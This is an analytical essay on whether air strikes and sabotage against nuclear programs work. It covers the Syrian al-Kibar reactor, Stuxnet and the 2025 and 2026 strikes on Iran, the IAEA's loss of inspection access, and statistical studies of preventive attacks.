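The answer came only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In July 2026 the new government wrote to the IAEA about a site it had discovered. Inspectors went there in August and had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the hidden material, according to Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, in ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes was fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026). Excavation at the bombed site has meanwhile uncovered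 the cooling system.

The IAEA now treats the reactor as confirmed. It also established that Syria had made the fuel itself at an undeclared plant and had set aside another site for planned reprocessing, the stage nobody could find in 2007. Grossi said the reactor was "almost completed" and of a type very efficient at producing material for weapons, but added that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board declared that Syria was no longer in breach.

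These findings make Israel's intelligence look better than it did in 2011 and the program look larger. They also show how much the strike missed. Yadlin says Israel aimed only at the main building, reasoning that any uranium Syria had would lose its value without a reactor. That proved roughly correct, but the fuel sat behind walls for years, partly during a civil war, and nobody outside the country could say where it was. The inspectors still do not know when Syria made the rods or who looked after them after the strike.

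### Why Iraq rebuilt and Syria apparently did not

Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build a second reactor. Its circumstances after the raid differed from Iraq's in several ways.

Iraq lost a declared reactor that had French staff and regular inspections, so it had something to gain by starting again in secret. Syria's program was secret from the start. The raid and the American disclosure that followed exposed part of it, and led the IAEA to press Syria for years for answers about the bombed site and three others.

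Iraq and Syria had each depended on a foreign supplier for their reactors. France declined to rebuild Osirak, even though Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. But Iraq could buy enrichment equipment from companies in several industrial countries, while Syria's only known supplier of reactor technology was North Korea. American officials said in 2008 that North Korean help had continued after the raid, so the supply may not have stopped entirely.

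Iraq could also put far more people and money into a second attempt. Ramberg concludes that bombing can end a program if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Syria told the IAEA that it was short of trained people, although it offered this as proof that the building could not have been a reactor. The discovery that Syrians had made tonnes of reactor fuel suggests that they were more capable than Syria claimed, though still far from able to replace a reactor on their own.

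After bombing the reactor, Israel also killed Mohammed Suleiman, the general who by most accounts ran the project for Assad. An Israeli sniper shot him at a resort on the Syrian coast on 1 August 2008. His death may have mattered a good deal because the program was so secret that even senior Syrian commanders did not know about it. The killing also makes it harder to credit the air strike alone for what happened afterwards.

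Because of later wars, neither case shows how the strike would have affected the country's weapons program in the long run. Iraq had nearly ten years between the raid and the Gulf War, and its own scientists estimated that it needed two or three more to build a bomb. Syria's civil war began less than four years after the strike there, and Assad, fighting for survival, could hardly have built a large reactor unnoticed. Islamic State fighters later held most of the province where al-Kibar had stood. That is perhaps the best argument for the 2007 strike, though nobody in the Israeli government could have foreseen it.

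Four years is a short time in which to judge whether a strike worked. Four years after Osirak, foreign governments had still not discovered Iraq's secret enrichment work, and an observer in 1985 might well have concluded that the raid had succeeded. The evidence on Syria is now stronger than the evidence on Iraq was then, because Syria's new government has opened the old sites and has little reason to protect Assad's secrets. In August 2026 inspectors visited two more locations and found no nuclear material or equipment, though they were still waiting for their sample results.

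## The strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities and what can be verified since

Iraq and Syria each depended on a single reactor, but by June 2025 Iran had three working enrichment plants, almost ten tonnes of enriched uranium, and engineers who had been building centrifuges for decades. Israel and the United States had already tried sabotage, and the United States had also tried sanctions and a negotiated deal. The two countries have now bombed Iran in two wars, and nobody outside Iran knows how much of the program is left.

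### Stuxnet, the killings and the 2015 deal

The first major attack on Iran's enrichment plants was a computer worm, Stuxnet, which journalists and former officials attribute to the United States and Israel. It infected the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, in the late 2000s. Centrifuges spin close to the limit their materials can withstand, so large changes in speed can wreck them. Stuxnet made the rotors spin too fast and then far too slowly, while showing operators recordings of normal readings. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges then installed. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant.

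In 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that the operation was meant to slow Iran's nuclear program and to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb. Obama administration officials estimated the delay at eighteen months to two years. Other experts doubted this, because Iran replaced the broken machines and went on producing enriched uranium.

Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, three with bombs and one with a gun. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment. The killings were presumably meant to remove expertise and frighten others away from the work, but no public evidence shows how much they delayed the program.

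The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain slowed the program. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, run about 5,000 simple centrifuges at Natanz and stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. It also shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. In terms of Fearon's theory, Iran was giving up part of its future strength. American officials calculated that Iran would now need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months, and inspectors would probably notice if it tried. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after ten to fifteen years.

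President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons work before it stopped in 2003. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law that ordered more enrichment and less inspection. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and the same week Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent. It had never before gone above 20 percent. Iran might have taken these steps anyway, to gain leverage over sanctions, but the sabotage did not make it more cautious. The 2020 law also did lasting damage to monitoring, and inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021.

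### June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA reported on nuclear work that Iran had hidden in earlier years. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* summarizes the report as containing clear evidence that Iran broke its obligations but no evidence of a current illicit program. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared the new plant at Isfahan the same day. Israel attacked the next morning, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet.

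Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could have a weapon within a year, or within a few months. American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to, according to Middle East Eye (2026), citing Reuters. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized one. Trump said he did not care what she had said and that Iran was "very close". Even on the shortest of these estimates, the attack was preventive rather than preemptive.

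Israel bombed nuclear sites, air defenses and missile forces, and killed military commanders and scientists. One of its ambassadors said that at least fourteen scientists were killed. Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment halls at Fordow. On 22 June American aircraft dropped fourteen GBU-57s, the largest American bunker-busting bombs, on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Trump announced that the enrichment facilities had been "completely and totally obliterated".

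### The war that began in February 2026

Eight months later Iran and the United States were negotiating again. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, attended their indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, refers to technical discussions expected in Vienna the following week. Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February.

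*Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists aims that Trump set out soon afterwards, from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. Yet American intelligence agencies thought that Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb, further than it had been before the first attack. In Bas and Coe's model, a government with that estimate would normally wait. Israel and the United States had other motives, including the chance to hit Iran while its forces were weak. They also had less reason to trust any estimate, because inspectors had not seen the bombed sites for eight months.

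The attackers seem to have damaged the nuclear program less than in 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, describes damage visible in satellite images to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water, which some reactors need. Iran also reported four attacks on the site of its nuclear power station at Bushehr. One damaged a structure about 350 meters from the reactor, which was loaded with fuel. Israel had bombed Osirak early to avoid hitting a running reactor. On 17 May a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, which had to rely on diesel generators. In a statement the IAEA (2026) released in June, Grossi called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo".

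By mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal, but did not settle the nuclear question. Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that by late August Trump was saying the United States was not negotiating, and Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

### Damage at the three main sites

The 2025 strikes hit seven declared facilities holding nuclear material at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab.

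| Site | Facilities hit in June 2025 | What outsiders know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Main enrichment plant, underground, and a smaller pilot plant | Both destroyed or badly damaged; more damage to entrances in March 2026 | State of the underground halls; how much enriched uranium is there |
| Fordow | Enrichment plant inside a mountain | Destroyed or badly damaged | State of the halls; how much enriched uranium is there |
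| Isfahan | Four plants that converted uranium or made fuel, and tunnels used to store enriched uranium | Extensive damage above ground | How much uranium is in the tunnels; location and state of the new enrichment plant |

Bombs can ruin an enrichment plant without collapsing it, because centrifuges are very sensitive to vibration. For that reason, Grossi expected very significant damage at Fordow from the force of the explosions alone. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, which analyzes IAEA data and satellite images, concluded that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have themselves said enrichment stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow.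 The officials may have a motive to play down what remains, but their account agrees with the other evidence.

The attack did less damage to the tunnels at Isfahan. According to CNN, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that American forces had not used bunker-busting bombs there because the site was too deep for them to work. The missiles may have blocked the entrances, but they probably left most of what was inside intact.

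### Competing estimates of the delay

Within days of the June 2025 strikes, officials disagreed about how long Iran's nuclear program had been delayed. An early report from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a delay of a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe replied that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Israel's atomic energy commission put the delay at "many years", while Grossi thought Iran could have a few groups of centrifuges spinning again within months.

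A year later, Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, put the delay at three to five years, although he too stressed that the uranium remained. American intelligence agencies were less optimistic. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports that their estimate had not changed since the previous summer, even after two months of a new war.

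| Date | Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency, early report | A few months | Setback to the program |
| June 2025 | CIA director | Years | Rebuilding of key facilities |
| June 2025 | Israel's atomic energy commission | Many years | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons |
| June 2025 | Grossi | Months | Restart of some enrichment |
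| July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | One to two years | Setback to the program |
| Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year | Time to build one bomb |
| June 2026 | Ben-Yishai | Three to five years | Setback to the program |

Some of these estimates are compatible. Iran could need many years to replace 22,000 centrifuges but only months to get a few hundred running. A government will care most about the longer timeline if it fears an arsenal, and more about the shorter one if it fears a single bomb.

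The estimate by US intelligence agencies is the most useful because it applies the same measure before and after the June 2025 strikes. The agencies estimated that Iran would have needed three to six months to build one bomb before the attack, and would need nine to twelve months after it. The attack therefore added between three and nine months. This is much less than the political statements implied, although the figures come from a few unnamed sources and nobody can check the reasoning behind them.

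That estimate also starts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb. If Iran had decided to in July 2025, it might have had one by the following summer. The estimate was the same ten months later, which suggests that analysts had seen no such decision and little rebuilding, and that the second war had done little more to slow the program. A White House spokeswoman responded to the report by repeating that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities", according to JNS (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with attacking again partly to stop an Iranian bomb.

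These figures also make the 2015 deal look better than many of its critics allowed. Under the deal, Iran was about a year from having enough uranium for one bomb, and would then have needed more time to build the weapon. After the two wars, Iran was nine months to a year from a finished bomb, with no inspectors to give warning. But the deal had expiry dates, and bombing was not the only alternative to it.

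### Why 441 kilograms matters so much

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at the agency's threshold of 25 kilograms each. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the stockpile, and the agency estimated the other 8 from Iran's production records.

This stock matters more than most of the buildings, as a short calculation shows. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Suppose Iran has one hidden cascade, a linked group of 174 centrifuges, each doing about 5 units a year, a reasonable figure for Iran's better models. The cascade then does about 870 units a year. The table gives the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 from different starting materials.

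| Starting material | Work needed for one bomb | Time with one cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 5,400 units | About 6 years |
| Uranium at 5 percent | About 1,070 units | About 15 months |
| Uranium at 60 percent | About 60 units | About 4 weeks |

The figures depend on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the waste (here 0.3, 1 and 20 percent respectively). They don't include the time needed to set up the cascade, turn the enriched gas into metal and build the weapon. Even so, 174 centrifuges are less than 1 percent of the number Iran reportedly lost, so a campaign could destroy more than 99 percent of a country's centrifuges and still leave enough to make fuel for a bomb every month, as long as the uranium enriched to 60 percent survived.

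The IAEA and Western governments believe most of Iran's enriched uranium survived the strikes, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) gives the Institute for Science and International Security's breakdown by site. Between 265 and 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan, up to 80 kilograms could be at Fordow, and the rest is probably at Natanz. Nobody has confirmed these figures on the ground.

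The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so workers could move it without heavy equipment if they could get into the tunnels. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe workers can get in through a narrow access point at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance in satellite images, and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran refused. The vehicles could have been there to move uranium or only to repair the entrance.

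Iran also had about 6,000 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent, which the IAEA cannot account for either. Making weapons from it would take much longer than from the 60 percent stock, but it contained at least as much uranium-235, up to 300 kilograms.

### How inspectors lost track of the program

The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium because a state could quickly divert enough for a bomb. Inspectors were in Iran when the bombing started in June 2025, and the agency withdrew them by the end of the month for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* says the law lets Iran's Supreme National Security Council withhold inspections until it is satisfied about security.

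Some inspections continued. On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume them. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun to restore the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 deal, and these returned on 28 September. President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but suspend the Cairo agreement, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports. Iran formally ended the agreement in November.

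Iran still let inspectors visit the sites that had not been bombed. By 27 February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power station in the early stages of construction. The second war ended this limited access.

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| Mid-June to late August 2025 | No facilities |
| Late August 2025 to February 2026 | Nearly all the undamaged facilities, but none of the bombed ones |
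| March to May 2026 | No facilities |
| June 2026 | Bushehr power station only |
| Rest of the summer of 2026 | No facilities |
| September to mid-November 2026 | Bushehr only |

Iran mainly argues that normal inspections cannot take place while it faces attack. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that such inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would harm its security. Grossi replied that Iran's obligations did not depend on whether it felt threatened. In September the four Western governments most involved argued that there was now no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

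Iran's security argument has some merit, even if its legal argument is weak. An inspector who finds intact centrifuges in a tunnel must report them, and the report goes to governments that have bombed Iran twice. Honest inspections would help an attacker work out which bombs had failed and what to hit next. But the same secrecy would protect a weapons program, and outsiders cannot tell from Iran's refusal of inspections whether it is guarding against another attack or hiding such a program.

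Diplomacy has not broken the deadlock. On 22 June 2026 Vice President JD Vance said Iran would let inspectors return, which he called "a major milestone". The next day Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for inspections at the bombed sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. China and Russia voted against the referral and are not expected to support new penalties, according to *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran.

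On 13 November 2026 Reuters reported that the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the new Isfahan plant or see the design plans. The agency still did not know where the plant was, but diplomats believed it was in the tunnel network where much of the uranium is stored. If so, Iran could have centrifuges and 60 percent enriched uranium in the same mountain. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that six days later the United States and its European allies told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of the stockpile a year and a half earlier. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, again ruled out inspections as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) from Press TV, part of Iranian state television.

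The loss of inspections also makes a settlement harder to negotiate. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that governments must now rely on their own intelligence, so talks cannot start from agreed facts. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a government that cannot see a program may attack on suspicion alone. The 2025 strikes removed much of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but they also made a later attack on weak evidence more likely.

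### The case that the strikes worked

Supporters of the strikes have a good case that they set back Iran's industrial capacity. Before June 2025, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within weeks, at plants that were already running. The Institute for Science and International Security found that the strikes had left those plants with "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium. To make a bomb now, Iran would have to recover its enriched uranium, install centrifuges somewhere, enrich the gas further and turn it into metal, now that it has lost its main conversion plants. Foreign intelligence agencies are watching the sites closely and might notice any of these steps.

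The loss of expertise may also delay Iran. Iraq's engineers had still not solved the main problems of bomb design after ten years of well-funded work. If Israel killed the few Iranians who understood these problems best, the delay could be longer than one would estimate from counting centrifuges. But Iran had documented its earlier weapons work in detail, as Israel learned when its agents stole part of the archive in 2018. Younger engineers could probably learn a good deal from whatever copies remain.

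There is no sign that Iran has built a bomb in the seventeen months since the first strikes, but this is weaker evidence that the strikes worked than it seems. If Gabbard was right, Iran was not building a bomb before the strikes either. A secret program could also have gone undetected, as Iraq's still was outside the country four years after the strike on Osirak.

### The case that they made matters worse

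Critics point first to the missing uranium. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the *New York Times* that "the capability is largely still there". Her statement understates the damage to the plants, but it is roughly consistent with the American estimate of how soon Iran could build one bomb.

They also argue that Iran now has a stronger motive to build a bomb. It stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, enriched uranium to just below weapons grade and, according to American intelligence, stopped short of building a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed it anyway, twice during negotiations. Iranian leaders could easily conclude that only a finished bomb would have protected them. The February attacks also killed Ali Khamenei, who by Gabbard's account had not authorized a weapon, and his son Mojtaba has replaced him. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions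 harden as war escalates?* (2026) raises the possibility that Iran's position will harden, but little public evidence shows what the new leadership wants. Iran's leaders might instead conclude that Israeli intelligence has penetrated the program so deeply that any attempt to build a bomb would bring a third war.

The critics' best evidence is that the attackers have already had to strike again. In the simple model of limited strikes, a government whose raids only delay a rival's program may be tempted into a much larger war. A war began eight months after the twelve days of bombing in June 2025 and was still unresolved after six months. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz that has not been inspected. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) describes a Pentagon agency hurrying to test weapons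 that might penetrate deeper than the GBU-57. This too fits the model, in which a second raid takes more resources and is less likely to work. The 2026 war fits imperfectly because it also had aims unconnected with the nuclear program, and Israel and the United States might have fought it even if the first strikes had succeeded completely.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The most useful evidence would be a physical count of the uranium, in which inspectors weigh the cylinders, take samples and compare the results with their prewar records. If nearly all the uranium enriched to 60 percent is still in the tunnels, the strikes and the surveillance since have probably kept Iran from using it, or Iran has chosen not to try. If much of it is gone, the critics are right about the greatest danger.

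Inspectors would need a fairly exact count, because about 50 kilograms of the 60 percent uranium, a ninth of the stock, would be enough for one bomb on the assumptions used above. But bombing may have crushed or burst some cylinders, and the gas inside reacts with moisture in the air. Inspectors might therefore find a shortfall and be unable for years to tell whether Iran had removed the uranium or the bombing had scattered it.

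Inspectors would also need to see the new Isfahan plant and Pickaxe Mountain, and to work out how many centrifuges Iran has made since February 2021. An empty hall at Isfahan would greatly strengthen the supporters' case, while a few hundred working centrifuges there would mean the strikes had missed the most important part of the program. The centrifuge count is important even if both sites are empty, because Iran could have put a small plant in an ordinary industrial building.

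None of this would show whether the attacks changed what Iran's leaders wanted. Historians would need records of the leaders' discussions before June 2025, after the first strikes and after Khamenei's death, or testimony from people who took part. If Iran decided to build a bomb only after the strikes, that would support the critics, while a secret order from before June 2025 would support Netanyahu's warnings. In Iraq such testimony came out only after the government had lost a war, and Syria opened its hidden sites only after Assad fell. An agreement might settle the question of Iran's uranium within months, but Iran's leaders would have little reason to open their files as well.

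## Statistical studies of attacks on nuclear programs

Iraq started a larger program after losing its reactor, Syria apparently did not, and nobody outside Iran knows what Iran will do. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which differences between them mattered. To compare more cases, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every one they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In a second study, they asked whether such attacks had worked.

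### Counting attacks and considered strikes

Fuhrmann and Kreps count an attack when a government uses force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons program in order to delay the bomb. They count serious consideration when a leader or cabinet-level official authorized a strike that never happened, when one government asked another to help attack a third, or when officials of that rank argued privately for a strike. Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev in 1963 should therefore count as serious consideration, but a contingency plan that military staff wrote on their own would not.

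Each observation in studies of this kind is usually a country-pair-year, meaning one possible attacker and one possible target in one year. Israel and Iraq in 1981, for example, is a separate observation from Israel and Iraq in 1982. The resulting sample is very large, but attacks are very rare in it. The second study, which runs to 2007, counts only 16, and the Syrian raid seems to be the only one after 2000.

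Most of the attacks took place during wars. The table gives those in Fuhrmann's survey other than Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

| Target | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | First commando raid failed; bombing in 1943 cost a few months' production; saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water in 1944 |
| Osirak, 1980 | Iran | Minor damage |
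| Bushehr power station, from 1984 | Iraq | Repeated raids, with varying damage |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | United States | Some plants badly damaged, others missed or unknown to the attackers |
| Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq, 1993 | United States | One method of enrichment significantly curtailed |
| Iraqi plant with tools for making centrifuges, 1998 | United States and Britain | Apparently the only nuclear-related target of a wider campaign |

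Some of the sixteen attacks fit the definition only loosely. Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a campaign against Iranian industry, and the United States hit Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. The attacks also come from only five rivalries, three of which involve Iraq, so they provide much less information than sixteen unrelated attacks would.

States also considered a variety of strikes that they did not carry out. India's leaders sought to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, in a joint operation with Israel. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved one plan, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1967 crisis. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear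 plant, but the United States did not help.

The United States weighed a strike on North Korea in 1994, after inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then defense secretary, later wrote that American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The crisis ended for a while with a deal in which North Korea agreed to stay in the treaty, and the United States and its allies agreed to supply it with power reactors.

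### Which programs states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear program if the two had fought before, if the other state was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. In their 2009 working paper, they wrote that states attack when they fear that the new nuclear power might use its weapons or become more aggressive in other ways. None of these factors measures the potential attacker's wealth.

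A history of violence between two states is nearly a requirement for one to attack the other's nuclear program. Algeria may have wanted a bomb and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two countries had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. However, the finding is partly a result of including wartime attacks in the sample, since states at war are by definition in violent conflict.

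The result for autocracies is harder to interpret. Every country without nuclear weapons whose program was attacked was undemocratic, although Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps suggest that autocrats seem more likely to use the bomb recklessly because few people at home can restrain them, a fear they consider usually overblown. The pattern may also arise because Britain, the United States and Israel made many of the attacks, and democracies had little reason to bomb one another. Egypt and Pakistan, both under authoritarian rule at the time, did consider striking democracies.

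Past conflict may have a large effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain. Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If this comes from a logistic model, which is common for yes-or-no outcomes, a one-unit rise in their measure of conflict multiplies the odds by about 17. A pair of states with a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance in a given year would then have a chance of about 17 in 1,000. Because the standard error is so large, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 110 in 1,000.

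Fox, Loomas and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction (with author data & code)*, reran the analysis and got the same coefficient, 2.844962 before rounding. This rules out a calculation error, but it does not test whether the result would hold with a different list of cases or another measure of conflict.

### How close the bomb is, and how strong the rival

Fuhrmann and Kreps mainly explain which programs states attack. Bas and Coe looked at timing. Their model predicts that a government will wait until a rival's bomb seems imminent. They used 219 cases with estimates of how close a program was to success. According to Chicago Policy Review, the chance of a peacetime attack was about 6 percent when the bomb seemed less than four years away and 1.9 percent when it seemed further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when the bomb seemed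 that close.

Bas and Coe conclude in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* that a program's progress and the intelligence about it explain most outcomes, contrary to earlier studies. Both approaches could be right, since a government might watch a program with alarm because of hostility but decide when to act based on the program's progress. The percentages for actual attacks deserve little weight because there were so few attacks. Six percent of all 219 cases would be only 13, and the real number was probably far lower, so one attack more or less in either group could change the comparison a great deal. The result for considered strikes is probably more reliable because there were more of them.

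Studies of military conflict in general cover more events than studies of attacks on nuclear programs. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison 2012) found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a bomb and drops sharply once it has one. This supports Bas and Coe's account of a dangerous period that ends when the state gets the bomb. But the risk did not fall below that of states that had never sought the bomb, so on this evidence a state that pursues one faces years of extra danger without ending up safer from attack.

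*Unfair fights*, another statistical study of rivals pursuing nuclear weapons, finds that conflict is most likely when a dominant state faces a weak but rising one. Many scholars had expected the most danger when a rising state was about to overtake its rival. A simple explanation from the bargaining model is that the dominant state loses less by attacking while its rival is still weak. The finding fits American interest in attacking China in the 1960s, though the United States did not attack.

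### Why retaliation did not seem to deter

The 2010 study's most surprising claim is that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not discourage attacks. Yet participants often recalled the opposite. American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because they expected severe military consequences. Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us" if they attacked Kahuta, and Bush worried about blowback from attacking Syria.

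Wartime cases may explain part of the difference. Once two countries are at war, the target is already retaliating as hard as it can, so bombing a reactor adds little to the attacker's losses. Iran risked far less by raiding Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, than Israel did in June 1981.

The study's treatment of considered strikes could also hide deterrence. If a government plans an attack but drops the plan for fear of retaliation, a measure that combines attacks and considered strikes records the same outcome as if it had attacked. Comparing only actual strikes avoids this problem, but there are so few that a real effect can easily fail to reach statistical significance. In his later survey, Fuhrmann still treated the negative consequences of an attack and its chance of success as reasons for restraint, while noting that many of these factors had been insignificant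 in the statistical work.

The finding on condemnation is easier to believe, because condemnation has usually done attackers little harm. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2024) finds that other countries have mostly responded to such operations with words alone, and that their response depends on whether the target speaks up. Syria, for example, stayed silent in 2007. Governments may have ignored the prospect of condemnation because they correctly expected it to be mild, and they might be more careful if they expected trade sanctions or the loss of an ally.

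### Whether attacks delay the bomb

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined whether each of the 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Their method is closer to a set of case studies than to a statistical test. They found that the peacetime raids caused a modest delay and that the wartime attacks caused less.

Attackers in wartime often missed their targets or did not know where the important plants were. In 1991, most of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Iraqi nuclear sites were unguided. The attacks on the heavy water plant in Norway did better than most because the German program had chosen to rely on heavy water and had no other source. Even so, the Allies had to attack the plant several times.

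Attacks can also work indirectly, by making foreign suppliers less willing to help. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak is the main example, though France did not refuse at once. In August 1981 it was reportedly still willing to rebuild the reactor, by January 1982 it planned to withhold weapons-grade fuel, and a 1983 agreement with Iraq did not include a new reactor. Iraq still bought centrifuge technology elsewhere. The effect should be even weaker against a country like Iran, which depends much less on foreign help.

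Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the successful attacks came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is also hardest to justify legally. Bas and Coe's results suggest that governments are most tempted to strike when a bomb seems near. If so, they will tend to attack after the best opportunity has passed, when the target has more plants, more trained people and perhaps a stock of fissile material that it can hide.

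A strike may also make the target try harder to build nuclear weapons, as critics of the Osirak raid argue. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) compared common ways of stopping weapons programs between 1945 and 2012. It found that lasting commitments to cooperate were the most effective way to persuade states to give up their programs, and that coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding them up. But governments may offer cooperation to countries already inclined to stop and threaten those that are not, which would make cooperation look more effective than it is.

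### Easy targets and missing cases

A similar problem affects the recorded success rate of air strikes. Suppose that ten countries have weapons programs. Three of the programs each depend on a single reactor, and a raid on any of them has a 90 percent chance of success. The other seven are spread over many sites, and a raid on any of them has a 20 percent chance. If governments attack only the three easy targets, the recorded success rate will be about 90 percent, although raids on all ten would succeed about 41 percent of the time on average. An official who used the recorded rate to plan an attack on a dispersed program would overestimate the chance of success more than fourfold.

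Israel's two peacetime raids both hit single reactors, which seriously limits how well their results apply to other kinds of target. The kind of target also affects what counts as success. According to a Belfer Center analysis of Osirak, bombing a research reactor could have quite different consequences from attacking a state that is mastering every stage of making nuclear fuel.

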